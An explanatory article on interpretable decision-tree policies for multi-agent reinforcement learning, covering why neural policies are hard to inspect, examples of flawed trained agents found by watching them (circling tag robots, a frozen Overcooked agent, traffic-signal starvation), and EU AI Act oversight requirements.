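# Interpretable policies for multi-agent reinforcement learning and their inspection by domain experts before deployment

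## Teams of learning agents and what it means to read a policy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on making such systems readable, lists air traffic control, train scheduling, cyber defence and autonomous driving among their uses. The strongest systems store what they have learned in neural networks, whose thousands to millions of numerical parameters nobody can read as a set of rules. One response is to give each decision-maker an *interpretable policy*, a decision rule that a person can read directly, such as a short series of yes/no questions. An expert in the field, such as a traffic engineer, could then check the rule for faults before the system is deployed.

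### Agents, rewards and a running example

An *agent* is one such decision-maker. At every time step it receives an *observation*, usually a list of numbers, and chooses an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Training adjusts that rule to raise the *return*, the total reward over a whole run, in which later rewards usually count for less:

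$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) set $\gamma$ to 0.95 in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, so a reward 24 steps away weighs about 0.29 times as much as an immediate one.

The same paper describes *cooperative navigation*, a task small enough to follow by hand. Three agents move on a flat square and must cover three landmarks without colliding. The task doesn't assign landmarks to agents, so the team must learn which agent covers which landmark. In the current version, documented in Farama's *Simple Spread*, an agent can move left, right, up or down or stay put, and a run ends after 25 steps. According to Farama's general guide, *MPE*, agents and landmarks start at random points with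 coordinates between −1 and 1.

According to the source code of Farama's *Simple Spread*, each agent observes 18 numbers. Four give the agent's own velocity and position, six give the offsets from the agent to the landmarks, and four give the offsets to its two teammates. The last four are for messages and stay at zero because the agents in this task send none. The observation does not include teammates' velocities or any indication of which landmark a teammate is heading for.

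Each agent's reward has a shared part and an individual part. The shared part is the negative sum of the distances from each of the three landmarks to its nearest agent. The individual part is −1 for each collision the agent is in. By default, each part has a weight of one half. Suppose the three distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two agents collide. The shared part is then −0.9. Each colliding agent receives half of −0.9 plus half of −1, or −0.95, while the third agent receives −0.45.

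### From one learner to a team

Researchers usually model such a task as a *Markov game*. It has a set of states; a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function for each agent; and a rule giving the probability of every possible next state. That probability depends only on the current state and all the agents' current actions, which is what "Markov" means. The agents may be teammates, rivals or some of each.

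The fully cooperative case, in which the agents share one reward and each sees only part of the state, is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as the tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$.

| Item | Meaning | In cooperative navigation |
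|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the agents | three |
| $S$ | the states, with a probability for each starting state | positions and velocities of everything on the square |
| $A_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | four directions, or no move |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the state and all the agents' actions | the physics of movement |
| $R$ | one reward for the team, given the state and all the agents' actions | closeness to landmarks, less collisions |
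| $O_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | lists of 18 numbers |
| $O$ | the probability of each set of observations, given the actions and the state they led to | reading offsets off the true positions |
| $H$ | the horizon, or number of steps | 25 |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor | 0.95, for example |

Cooperative navigation fits the Dec-POMDP model a little loosely. In a Dec-POMDP all agents share a single reward, but here only the agents that collide receive the collision penalty. Agents can also see nearly everything by default, including every position, though Farama offers an option that limits an agent's view to its nearest neighbours.

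A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a *joint policy*, which consists of one local policy per agent. Since an agent cannot see the full state, its best action may depend on something it saw earlier, so in general a local policy takes the agent's whole history as input. Amato calls a policy that uses only the latest observation *reactive*, and warns that it can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, although it can do well where little is hidden. A reactive policy gives a reader far fewer inputs to consider. At the last step of a cooperative navigation run, the latest observation contains 18 numbers, while the history contains 450 observed numbers. The decision trees of Milani and colleagues are reactive.

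Even tiny problems can have too many joint policies to try them all. By Amato's rough count, an agent has $|A_i|^{|O_i|^H}$ possible deterministic policies. With five actions, two possible observations and three steps, that is 390,625 policies for one agent and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ combinations for a team of three. Practical methods therefore learn from sampled experience.

Many of them learn a *Q-value*, the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation and following the policy from then on. In symbols, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s^t = s, a^t = a]$. An agent just to the left of an uncovered landmark should have a higher Q-value for moving right than for moving left. The gap between the two values measures how much the choice matters, and the methods that copy networks into trees use it.

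When several agents learn at once, their Q-values become outdated as the other agents' policies change. Suppose agent 1 has learned to head for landmark A because agent 2 always goes to B. With further training, agent 2 starts going to A as well. Agent 1 may then receive the same observation and take the same action as before, but now the agents collide. From agent 1's position the environment has changed, although the physics has not. In Lowe and colleagues' formal statement, the probability of the next state, given the current state and one agent's action, depends on the other agents' policies, which change during training. Given the actions of *all* the agents, that probability no longer depends on the policies that produced them.

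The learning signal is also noisy, because an agent's reward depends on what the other agents do. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which $N$ agents each pick one of two actions at random and score only if they all pick the same one. The probability that a single sample pushes training in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$.

The usual remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. In its most common form, a second network called a *critic* estimates Q-values during training from information about the whole team, $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to improve each agent's policy. The policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, takes only that agent's observation, and the critic is not used after training. Lowe and colleagues tested this on a task in which one agent must tell another which landmark to approach. The second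 agent reached the right landmark 84% of the time when trained with a central critic, compared with 32% for the same kind of learner without one.

To Amato's knowledge, nobody has formally defined centralized training for decentralized execution. In practice, the term covers any use of information or coordination that is available in training but not afterwards. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the training usually takes place in a simulator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and a survey of transport applications, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), describe the approach as dominant, though the survey adds that some settings cannot supply the central infrastructure the training needs.

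This arrangement makes inspection easier in one respect, because the deployed system is a set of separate rules, one per agent, each with a known and limited list of inputs. But it is harder to see whether the rules work together, since an inspector can't determine that from any single rule.

### A policy small enough to read

A *decision tree* policy is a set of yes/no tests that ends in an action. Each internal node compares some quantity computed from the observation with a threshold, in the definition that Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) give in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, and each leaf holds an action. The *depth* of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path. Here is a tree of depth two for one agent in cooperative navigation, invented for illustration:

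```
Is landmark A to the right of the agent?  (horizontal offset > 0)
|
+-- yes: Is landmark A above the agent?   (vertical offset > 0)
|        +-- yes: move up
|        +-- no:  move right
|
+-- no:  Is landmark A above the agent?   (vertical offset > 0)
         +-- yes: move left
         +-- no:  move down
```

Read aloud, the policy is: "If landmark A is to my right and above me, I move up. If it is to my right and not above me, I move right. If it is above me and not to my right, I move left. Otherwise I move down."

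A reader can trace the agent's path from the tree. If the agent starts below and to the left of landmark A, it moves up until it is above the landmark, then right until it is past it, then down, left and up again, circling the landmark without ever stopping there. A tree of depth two has at most four leaves and the task has five actions, so any tree of this size omits at least one action, and this one has no leaf for staying put.

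The second fault is that none of the tests involves a teammate. If another agent is already on landmark A, this one still heads there, and if all three agents ran the same tree, they would crowd around A and leave B and C uncovered. Giving the teammates trees that aim at B and C would divide the work, but the agents could still collide on the way. Chen and colleagues found that trees of depth four did better on cooperative navigation than trees of depth two or three. Their explanation is that the best policy has to take account of both the landmarks and the other agents, and the shallower trees are too small to do this.

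### What "interpretable" means

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers freely call models interpretable without defining the word, as it would seem natural to do with that small tree. The paper is mainly about models that predict labels from data, and it distinguishes three senses in which such a model can be transparent. All three apply to policies, with some adjustment.

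A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. For a policy, the output is the agent's next action. Lipton points out that a tree can be simulatable in one sense and not in another, because its total size grows much faster than the length of a single path. Milani and colleagues allowed trees up to depth six. A tree of that depth needs at most six tests for any one decision but can contain 63, so a team of three such trees can contain 189. Keeping the whole team's behaviour in mind is therefore harder than working out one action. Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

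*Decomposability* requires an intuitive explanation for each part of the model, including its inputs. The test "Landmark A is to the right" easily meets this requirement, but a test on a weighted sum of the agent's velocity and a teammate's offset probably doesn't, however shallow the tree. Decomposability depends on the features at least as much as on the form of the policy.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure, such as whether anyone can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Lipton notes that such proofs exist for linear models but not for deep learning. Milani and colleagues credit small trees with all three senses of transparency, but they describe the third as verifiability, which is a property of the finished tree. A tree that imitates a neural network may be easy to verify even though the process that produced it includes the network's training,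 which is still opaque. An expert who inspects policies before deployment has more use for verifiability and the first two senses than for algorithmic transparency as Lipton defined it.

Transparency in any of these senses differs from *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. Such explanations don't reduce the model's performance, but they can misdescribe it. Lipton gives the example of a system in which one model learns to act and a second generates verbal explanations. The second model is trained to match explanations that human players had given, so its output may sound plausible and still misdescribe the first model's decisions.

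A decision tree copied from a neural network is a post-hoc explanation if the network still controls the agent, and an interpretable policy if the tree takes over. Milani and colleagues use VIPER, a tree-copying method for single agents, in the second way, though others class it as post-hoc. A fault that a reader finds in the tree is a fault in the system if the tree controls the agent, but it may exist only in the description if the network does.

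The word "expert" has two meanings in this literature. Milani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use it for the neural network that a tree imitates. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use "domain expert" for someone who contributes knowledge of the field. Below, a *domain expert* is always a person, the *teacher network* is the neural policy being imitated, and the *student* is the simpler policy that imitates it.

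## Why neural network policies resist inspection

Without a student policy to read, a domain expert would have to check the teacher networks directly. Anyone with the file can look up every number in such a network and compute its action for any observation, but it is hard to work out from those numbers how the agent behaves in general. There are several obstacles, and a readable tree removes only some of them.

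### Thousands of numbers without meanings

Lowe and colleagues mostly used policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant called a *bias*, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. In cooperative navigation, where an agent receives 18 numbers and chooses among five actions, the weights and biases of one such policy come to

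$$(18 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 5 + 5) = 1216 + 4160 + 325 = 5701.$$

A team of three has 17,103, and this is a small network by the standards of the field.

A decision tree of depth four has at most 15 tests and 16 leaves. Writing it out takes at most 46 entries, with a feature and a threshold for each test and an action for each leaf. A single decision uses at most four of the tests, while the network carries out 5,568 multiplications for every decision.

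The size of a neural network is probably a lesser problem than the fact that its weights, unlike a test such as "landmark A is to the right", mean nothing on their own. One weight might link the vertical offset of landmark B to the 37th unit of the first layer. Its influence on the action depends on the other 17 inputs, on whether that unit's total is positive, and on what all 64 units of the next layer do with the result. Even the size of a weight is hard to interpret, because doubling every weight and the bias going into a unit and halving every weight coming out of it leaves the agent's behavior unchanged.

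### Simple questions that take too long to answer

The expert could have a computer answer questions about the policy instead of reading the numbers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard such questions are to answer for different kinds of model. Their models take a list of yes/no features and return yes or no, so for a policy the output might be whether the agent moves left. The examples below are invented.

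| Query | Example, for an agent that is moving left | Decision trees | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Could changing at most two features alter the decision? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Do "landmark on the left" and "no teammate near" guarantee the move, whatever else is true? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Is there any pair of features that guarantees the move? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
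| Count completions | With a teammate near, in how many of the possible observations does the agent move left? | polynomial time | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no algorithm runs in polynomial time on every model if P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems are slow to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check.

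To answer the first query for a tree, a program can visit each leaf that holds a different decision, count the tests on its path that the present observation fails, and take the smallest count. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves. A network has no such list of cases, and its units can imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1, and one that computes $\max(0, 1 - x)$ swaps 0 and 1. Units like these can reproduce any logical formula, so a method that answered the query quickly for every network would also solve notoriously hard problems about formulas.

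Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, and the claim that it is harder for neural networks requires the further assumption that NP differs from $\Sigma_2^p$.

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) apply the result to policies and write that no algorithm can answer such requests about multilayer networks in polynomial time. This is a little too strong, because the theorem concerns the worst case and a particular network with 5,701 parameters may be manageable. The theorem also covers only single decisions on yes/no inputs, while the agents here receive continuous inputs and make many decisions.

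Measuring computing time against the size of the model doesn't account for how large the model is. Consider a rule that fires when an odd number of 18 yes/no features are true. A network with one layer of 18 units can compute it, but a tree needs $2^{18}$, or 262,144, leaves. Queries on that tree still run in time polynomial in its size, but nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. Their result supports a preference for trees that are also small.

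One way to understand a network is to search for a *circuit*, a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many such searches are also intractable, and hard even to approximate. This holds even for shallow networks, though some more modest queries are tractable.

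### A memory the observation does not show

The policy counted above is reactive, so the same observation always leads to the same output. When agents see only part of the state, designers often use a *recurrent* network, which carries a list of numbers called the *hidden state* from one step to the next. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, use an update of this form:

$$h_i^t = f(h_i^{t-1}, o_i^t, u_i^{t-1})$$

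Agent $i$'s new hidden state $h_i^t$ depends on its previous hidden state, its latest observation $o_i^t$ and its last action $u_i^{t-1}$. Its next action depends on $h_i^t$.

Suppose an agent in cooperative navigation has a limited view, sees no teammate, and is equally far from landmarks A and B. If a teammate passed four steps ago heading for A, the agent goes to B; if the teammate was heading for B, the agent goes to A. An expert comparing the two moments finds identical observations but different actions. The explanation is in the hidden state, perhaps 64 unlabeled numbers. Sun and colleagues note that such representations give limited insight into individual decisions.

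Some teams of agents can do without memory. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, compared recurrent and memoryless networks on common test tasks. The two did almost equally well in two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The memoryless networks did better in a set of tasks where several agents each control part of one robot's body. In such tasks, a designer can drop the memory with little or no loss of performance. But when they gave agents partners that repeated a fixed cycle of actions from a random starting point, the recurrent networks worked out the cycle and the memoryless ones did worse. Memory therefore remains an obstacle to inspection in tasks that depend on the past.

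Neural network policies have become less resistant to inspection in at least one case. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found plans inside a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and showed that altering those plans alters what the agent does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then read the plans directly from the hidden state, which consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of these channels, high values mark squares from which a box or the agent will later move, and many of the 59 track moves in only one direction. Erasing what those 59 channels had stored cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

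The researchers did interpret part of the network's hidden memory, and the main findings recurred in four other trained networks, but they could not name a pattern in 21 channels. The network was also a favourable subject because Sokoban has only one agent and each number in the memory belongs to a square of the board, so a reader can see what it refers to. A plain list of 64 numbers has no such layout.

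### One action rarely shows what a policy is for

When an agent in cooperative navigation moves right, it may be heading for a landmark, getting out of a teammate's way, or following one side of an endless loop, like the agent whose depth-two tree made it circle landmark A. An observer can distinguish these cases only by watching the later steps. Chen and colleagues say that long time horizons and complex states make the behaviour of such agents hard to predict and verify.

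Nobody can check every sequence of actions a policy could take. One agent with five actions and 25 steps has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ possible sequences, and a team of three has about $3 \times 10^{52}$. Checking decisions one at a time also gives limited reassurance, because small error rates add up over a run. If a policy chooses wrongly at 2% of steps, independently each time, about 40% of 25-step runs contain at least one mistake. Each mistake changes what the agent observes next and may lead it into situations that no one thought to examine.

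A policy can also choose the right actions for the wrong reason. Kohler and colleagues point to agents that exploit a feature that merely accompanied success in training. Such an agent acts exactly as a sound one would until the feature no longer accompanies success. Maps of which inputs mattered to a decision can raise the suspicion of this problem, but Kohler and colleagues observe that these maps do not show how the policy used those inputs.

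Some of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified in the Sokoban work also help here because they predict moves more than ten steps ahead. One snapshot can therefore reveal where a box is meant to go before the agent pushes it. Nobody has anything comparable for most policies. Trees do not remove this obstacle either, as the circling agent showed.

### Coordination lies between the policies

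Suppose now that the expert could read each network completely. With two agents and two landmarks, the possible outcomes are these:

| | Agent 2 goes to A | Agent 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes to A** | collision, B uncovered | both covered |
| **Agent 1 goes to B** | both covered | collision, A uncovered |

Whether "go to A" is a good policy for agent 1 depends entirely on agent 2, so even a complete account of agent 1's network would not show whether the policy is good. Coordination is therefore a property of the set of policies. Training picks one of the two workable arrangements, and the result is a *convention*, a regular way of acting that succeeds because the partners share it.

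Tessera and colleagues built a game in which each of four agents observes the last actions of its two neighbours, then chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Recurrent agents that trained together scored 9.97. Agents that received no observations scored 8.94 with a recurrent network and 9.23 with a memoryless one. Even when agents could observe their neighbours, their actions had only a weak statistical link to their observations or hidden states. They had settled on a routine that each could predict. An expert who inspected one of these networks would find that the agent's observations had little effect on its actions, but not why it chose those actions, because the reason was in the other three networks. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed policies, the recurrent agents' score fell to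 4.80.

*Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, 2026) examines the links between agents in combat teams with three roles. Its networks use *attention*, a component that divides a weight of 1 among an agent's teammates. The weights show which role draws on information about which other role. Hong scores their unevenness at 0.246, against 0.055 for a comparable measure on plain networks. This comparison seems weak, because perfectly even attention to the two teammates would score about 0.236 on Hong's published averages. The matrix of weights has nine entries, and three are always zero because no agent attends to itself. The weights also vary between training runs. With three runs, the attacking role seemed to attend mostly to the front-line role, but with five it leaned slightly towards the support role, at 0.527 to 0.473. Hong also cautions that attention weights are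 not causal explanations.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) analyzes all the agents' networks together. The method measures how much information each pair of agents' hidden states shares, then divides the agents into two groups where the shared information is weakest. The agents in its reinforcement learning experiments have only 32 hidden units each. The division can suggest which agents are working together, but it doesn't show how they cooperate.

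The most exact results come from watching agents play rather than examining their networks. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that swapping partners, as Tessera and colleagues did, reveals that a convention existed but not what it was. They used Hanabi, where a program can compute the exact probability that playing a card will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. If plays fail less often than that, the players are probably inferring more from the hints than their literal content. The gap between the computed and actual failure rates was 1.57 percentage points for agents trained to take past actions literally and 21.68 points for the most convention-reliant agents in the study. For those agents, it reached 40.3 points on cards that a partner had just picked out with a colour hint.

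So conventions can be located and measured, at least in a game whose rules provide an exact baseline, which a road junction lacks. Even in Hanabi, reading a gap from the baseline as a convention is an interpretation, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap.

Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays in the situations where the agents relied on conventions most. Blocking plays in one situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. An inspector who disabled one convention and saw the score hold steady could easily conclude that the team had never needed it.

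## What a domain expert looks for before deployment

Training produces a score automatically, while reading a policy takes an expert's time, so inspection is worthwhile only if it finds faults that the score misses. Zhang (2024) argues in *Advancing Sample Efficiency and Explainability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the real-world risk in uses such as air traffic control makes it necessary to learn policies that people can inspect and understand before deployment. "Necessary" may be too strong, because thorough testing might find the same faults.

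### What a good score can miss

A reward function includes only what its designer thought of and could measure. In cooperative navigation, the reward depends on the agents' distances to landmarks and on collisions. A team whose members repeatedly narrowly miss each other can therefore score as well as one whose members keep a safe distance, but someone who runs warehouse robots would object to the near misses.

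Test runs also rule out less than they seem to. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently each time, the probability that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Chen and colleagues scored their final traffic-signal policies over ten runs, which suits their purpose of comparing average performance. But ten runs would miss a fault present in 26% of runs about one time in twenty. Ruling out a fault that appears in 0.1% of runs with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without the fault.

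Even then, the result holds only for situations like the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues' two traffic scenarios each reproduce a single rush hour, from 7 to 8 am in Cologne and from 4 to 5 pm in Ingolstadt. An expert can't learn from repeating them how the signals behave at 3 am or after a football match.

### Robots that won by driving in circles

A policy can also earn its score in a way that its designers would reject. Zabounidis and colleagues found an example in a game of tag between wheeled robots on a play area six feet square. Two attackers try to reach a goal and two defenders try to stop them. A robot can tag an opponent only when it is close to the opponent and facing it, and a tagged robot is out of play. The defenders win if they tag both attackers or if time runs out. Only the defenders learned. In training, the attackers swept in from the left, swept in from the right or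 acted at random, with equal probability.

The researchers trained the defenders in simulation and then ran them on the robots without further training. The baseline, an ordinary neural policy, won 35% of 20 real games, while two policies built around an expert's concepts won 25% and 10%. The baseline's robots were driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever the attackers did, but anyone who saw only the scores would have picked that policy.

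The rules of the game suggest how such a policy can win at all. A robot that keeps turning and tagging will sometimes happen to face a nearby attacker, and attackers that act at random may fail to reach the goal even if nobody stops them. If the real games used the three attacking strategies equally often, a defence that beat only the random attackers would win about a third of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues' own explanation is that training got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve.

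A more carefully designed reward might not have helped, because the reward already penalized missing a tag and not facing an opponent.

Twenty games are too few to rank the policies. The baseline won seven and the better concept policy won five, a gap that chance could easily produce. The case still clearly shows that a passable score can come from behaviour no practitioner would accept. Anyone planning to use these robots against opponents who learn would want to know about the rotation, since an attacker could presumably watch it and time a run accordingly.

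The researchers noticed the circling by watching the robots, which showed only what the robots did in those games. If the policy had been a readable rule with no test on an opponent's position, reading it would have established that they do the same in every game. An inspector could come fairly close to establishing this for the neural policy by changing the opponents' positions in recorded games and checking whether the robots' actions change. Because the network has a memory, the inspector would have to replay whole stretches of play, not just single observations.

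### A cooking agent that froze

In the tag game, a person could see the fault as soon as the robots moved. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang et al., 2024) describes a fault that appears only with certain partners. Its test environment is a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a shared score by making and delivering soups.

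In one kitchen, the work areas form a ring around a central counter. A human player would naturally put ingredients on the counter for the partner to pick up, so that both walk less. Paleja and colleagues tried this with a publicly available agent that other researchers had trained with simulated human-like partners. When the human placed an ingredient on the counter at the start, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining episode before putting an onion in a pot, and the team scored 0. When the human instead followed the agent's routine, in which each cook fetches ingredients separately and both move clockwise, the team scored 40.

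These figures come from a demonstration, not an average over many players. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the human's strategy may have been missing from the data used to build the agent's training partners. If so, no number of test runs with those same partners would have revealed the freeze.

Their second example uses a different kitchen, where soups with mixed ingredients earn more but require the cooks to pass ingredients across the counter. The researchers scripted two simple teams. The team whose cooks worked alone scored 306, and the team whose cooks shared ingredients scored 408, a third more. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, a method that prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with many different ones, scored about the same as the scripted team that worked alone. Paleja and colleagues attribute this to the training partners, about a third of which acted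 completely at random, so the agent learned to work without help. That seems plausible, though they did not test it by removing the random partners.

A score near 306 looks low only to someone who knows that handovers are possible and worth the extra steps. Domain experts help largely by comparing what the team does with their idea of what it should do.

### Checking a set of traffic signals

Traffic engineers have many such ideas. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, each agent controls one junction. Every 20 seconds it selects a *phase*, a combination of green lights that lets traffic from certain lanes through. The seven junctions in the Ingolstadt corridor have 1,944 combinations of phases at each step. The score is queue length, so lower is better.

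Here is a small tree for one junction between a main road and a side street, invented for illustration:

```
Are more than 5 vehicles queuing on the main road?
|
+-- yes: green for the main road
|
+-- no:  Is any vehicle waiting on the side street?
         +-- yes: green for the side street
         +-- no:  green for the main road
```

An engineer would probably look first for *starvation*, where one approach waits too long for a green light. The tree has no test on waiting time, so the side street stays red for as long as the main-road queue exceeds five. In ordinary traffic the queue may drop to five or fewer every minute or two, so the problem doesn't show up in test runs, but after a football match the queue may stay above five for an hour.

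This could even produce a better score. Suppose that after the match the tree leaves an average of 12 vehicles queuing on the main road and 3 on the side street, where the three drivers have waited an hour. That is 15 vehicles in all. A rule that interrupted the main road every two minutes might average 16 and 1, or 17 in all, and so score worse than the tree.

The engineer next checks how often the tree changes phase. With six vehicles on the main road, the tree gives that road a green light. If the queue drops to four and a vehicle is waiting on the side street, the tree switches the green light to the side street. Two more vehicles arrive on the main road, the queue returns to six, and the tree switches back. The signal could change every 20 seconds, and if each change takes five seconds of amber and red, nobody moves for a quarter of the time. To rule out conflicting green lights, the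 engineer needs to check the fixed list of phases rather than the policy, because the agent can only choose from that list.

The tree makes it easy to trace what happens when a detector fails. If the main-road detector sticks at nine vehicles, the side street never gets a green light. If it sticks at zero, the main road waits until the side street is empty.

The hardest check is how a junction's policy affects its neighbours. A green light at one junction sends a group of vehicles towards the next, and if the road between them is short and already full, those vehicles may block the first junction. The tree above doesn't test for space beyond the junction, which should worry an engineer. But whether the road fills up depends on the other junction's tree, the length of the road and the traffic, so the engineer has to run a simulation to find out.

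| Check | What test runs can establish | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Starved approaches | the longest wait in those runs | whether anything limits the wait in other conditions |
| Rapid phase changes | how often the signal switched | the readings at which it switches back and forth |
| Sensor faults | the effect of each fault that someone simulated | which detectors each decision depends on |
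| Neighbouring junctions | queues and blockages in the simulated network | whether a decision uses any information about the neighbours |
| Missing information, such as waiting pedestrians | poor treatment of pedestrians, if the simulator includes them | little, because the list of inputs is enough |

The queue-length score is not enough for most of these checks. Detailed logs of the runs help a lot, and engineers can keep them as easily for a neural policy as for a tree. Engineers need the rule itself to check claims about every possible situation, such as "no vehicle ever waits more than two minutes", and to get clues about which situations to simulate. Checking a claim about waiting times also requires assumptions about how traffic moves.

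A readable policy is also easier to repair. Once the engineer has found the missing test on waiting time, they can simply add it to the tree, whereas correcting a neural policy usually means changing the reward or the training data and training again. But the repaired junction will send traffic to its neighbours in a different pattern, so the engineer must test the whole corridor again.

### What European law will require

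The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system took a particular action.

Two of the act's requirements for high-risk systems are directly relevant to inspection. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to understand its outputs and use them appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including detecting anomalies.

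Neither provision specifically requires an interpretable policy. *Article 13*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", so a supplier might argue that a neural policy with good documentation and a monitoring screen is transparent enough. A city with only a queue-length score would find it harder to argue that its staff understood the system's limitations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address the oversight requirement, because it concerns what people understand and whether they notice their own tendency to over-rely on the system.

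As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety law covers. Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

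Whether a traffic signal controller counts as high-risk depends on what it does and who operates it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as a high-risk example. Software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not high-risk. A team of agents that selects signal phases seems to belong with the first example, even though its training objective is to shorten queues. But the classification applies only if a member state has identified the operator as a *critical entity*, an organisation that provides an essential service. The same controller could therefore carry the duties of a high-risk system in one city and not in another.

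The draft also covers systems outside Annex III. AI built into civil aviation or rail products can count as high-risk through product safety law, which matters for the air traffic uses that Zhang mentions.

Under the draft, the European Commission would consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm when deciding whether a system is a safety component. This favours engineers who would rather add safeguards than read policies, because a separate device that blocks conflicting green lights might count against a high-risk classification.

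### Whether testing and limits could do the work instead

A sceptic could accept everything in the engineer's checklist and still see no need to read a policy. Engineers could simulate thousands of hours of traffic, including stuck detectors and football crowds, and have a program search the logs for long waits. They could then switch the system on at quiet hours with someone watching, and extend its use gradually. A separate layer of software could enforce limits on whatever the policy selects: no red light longer than two minutes, no green light shorter than ten seconds, and a return to fixed timings if a detector fails. As long as the limit on red lights works, it hardly matters whether the policy alone would have kept the side street waiting indefinitely.

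This argument is strong for a single junction. Engineers can define the worst outcomes in advance, and a limit holds for any policy, including an uninterpretable network or a decision tree that someone has misread.

Simulation is the weakest part of the plan. In the tag experiment, the better concept policy won 83% of simulated games but only 25% of real ones, while the baseline won 19% in simulation and 35% on real robots. Twenty real games are too few to be sure that the ranking changed, but the concept policy's drop is too large to be due to chance, and only a trial on real robots could reveal it.

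That trial was in effect a small staged rollout, and the researchers learned about the drop before anyone relied on the robots. But the policy that drove in circles scored better, so someone still had to watch the robots and judge that their behaviour made no sense. Watching is feasible with four robots on a small floor, but much less so with seven junctions over several weeks.

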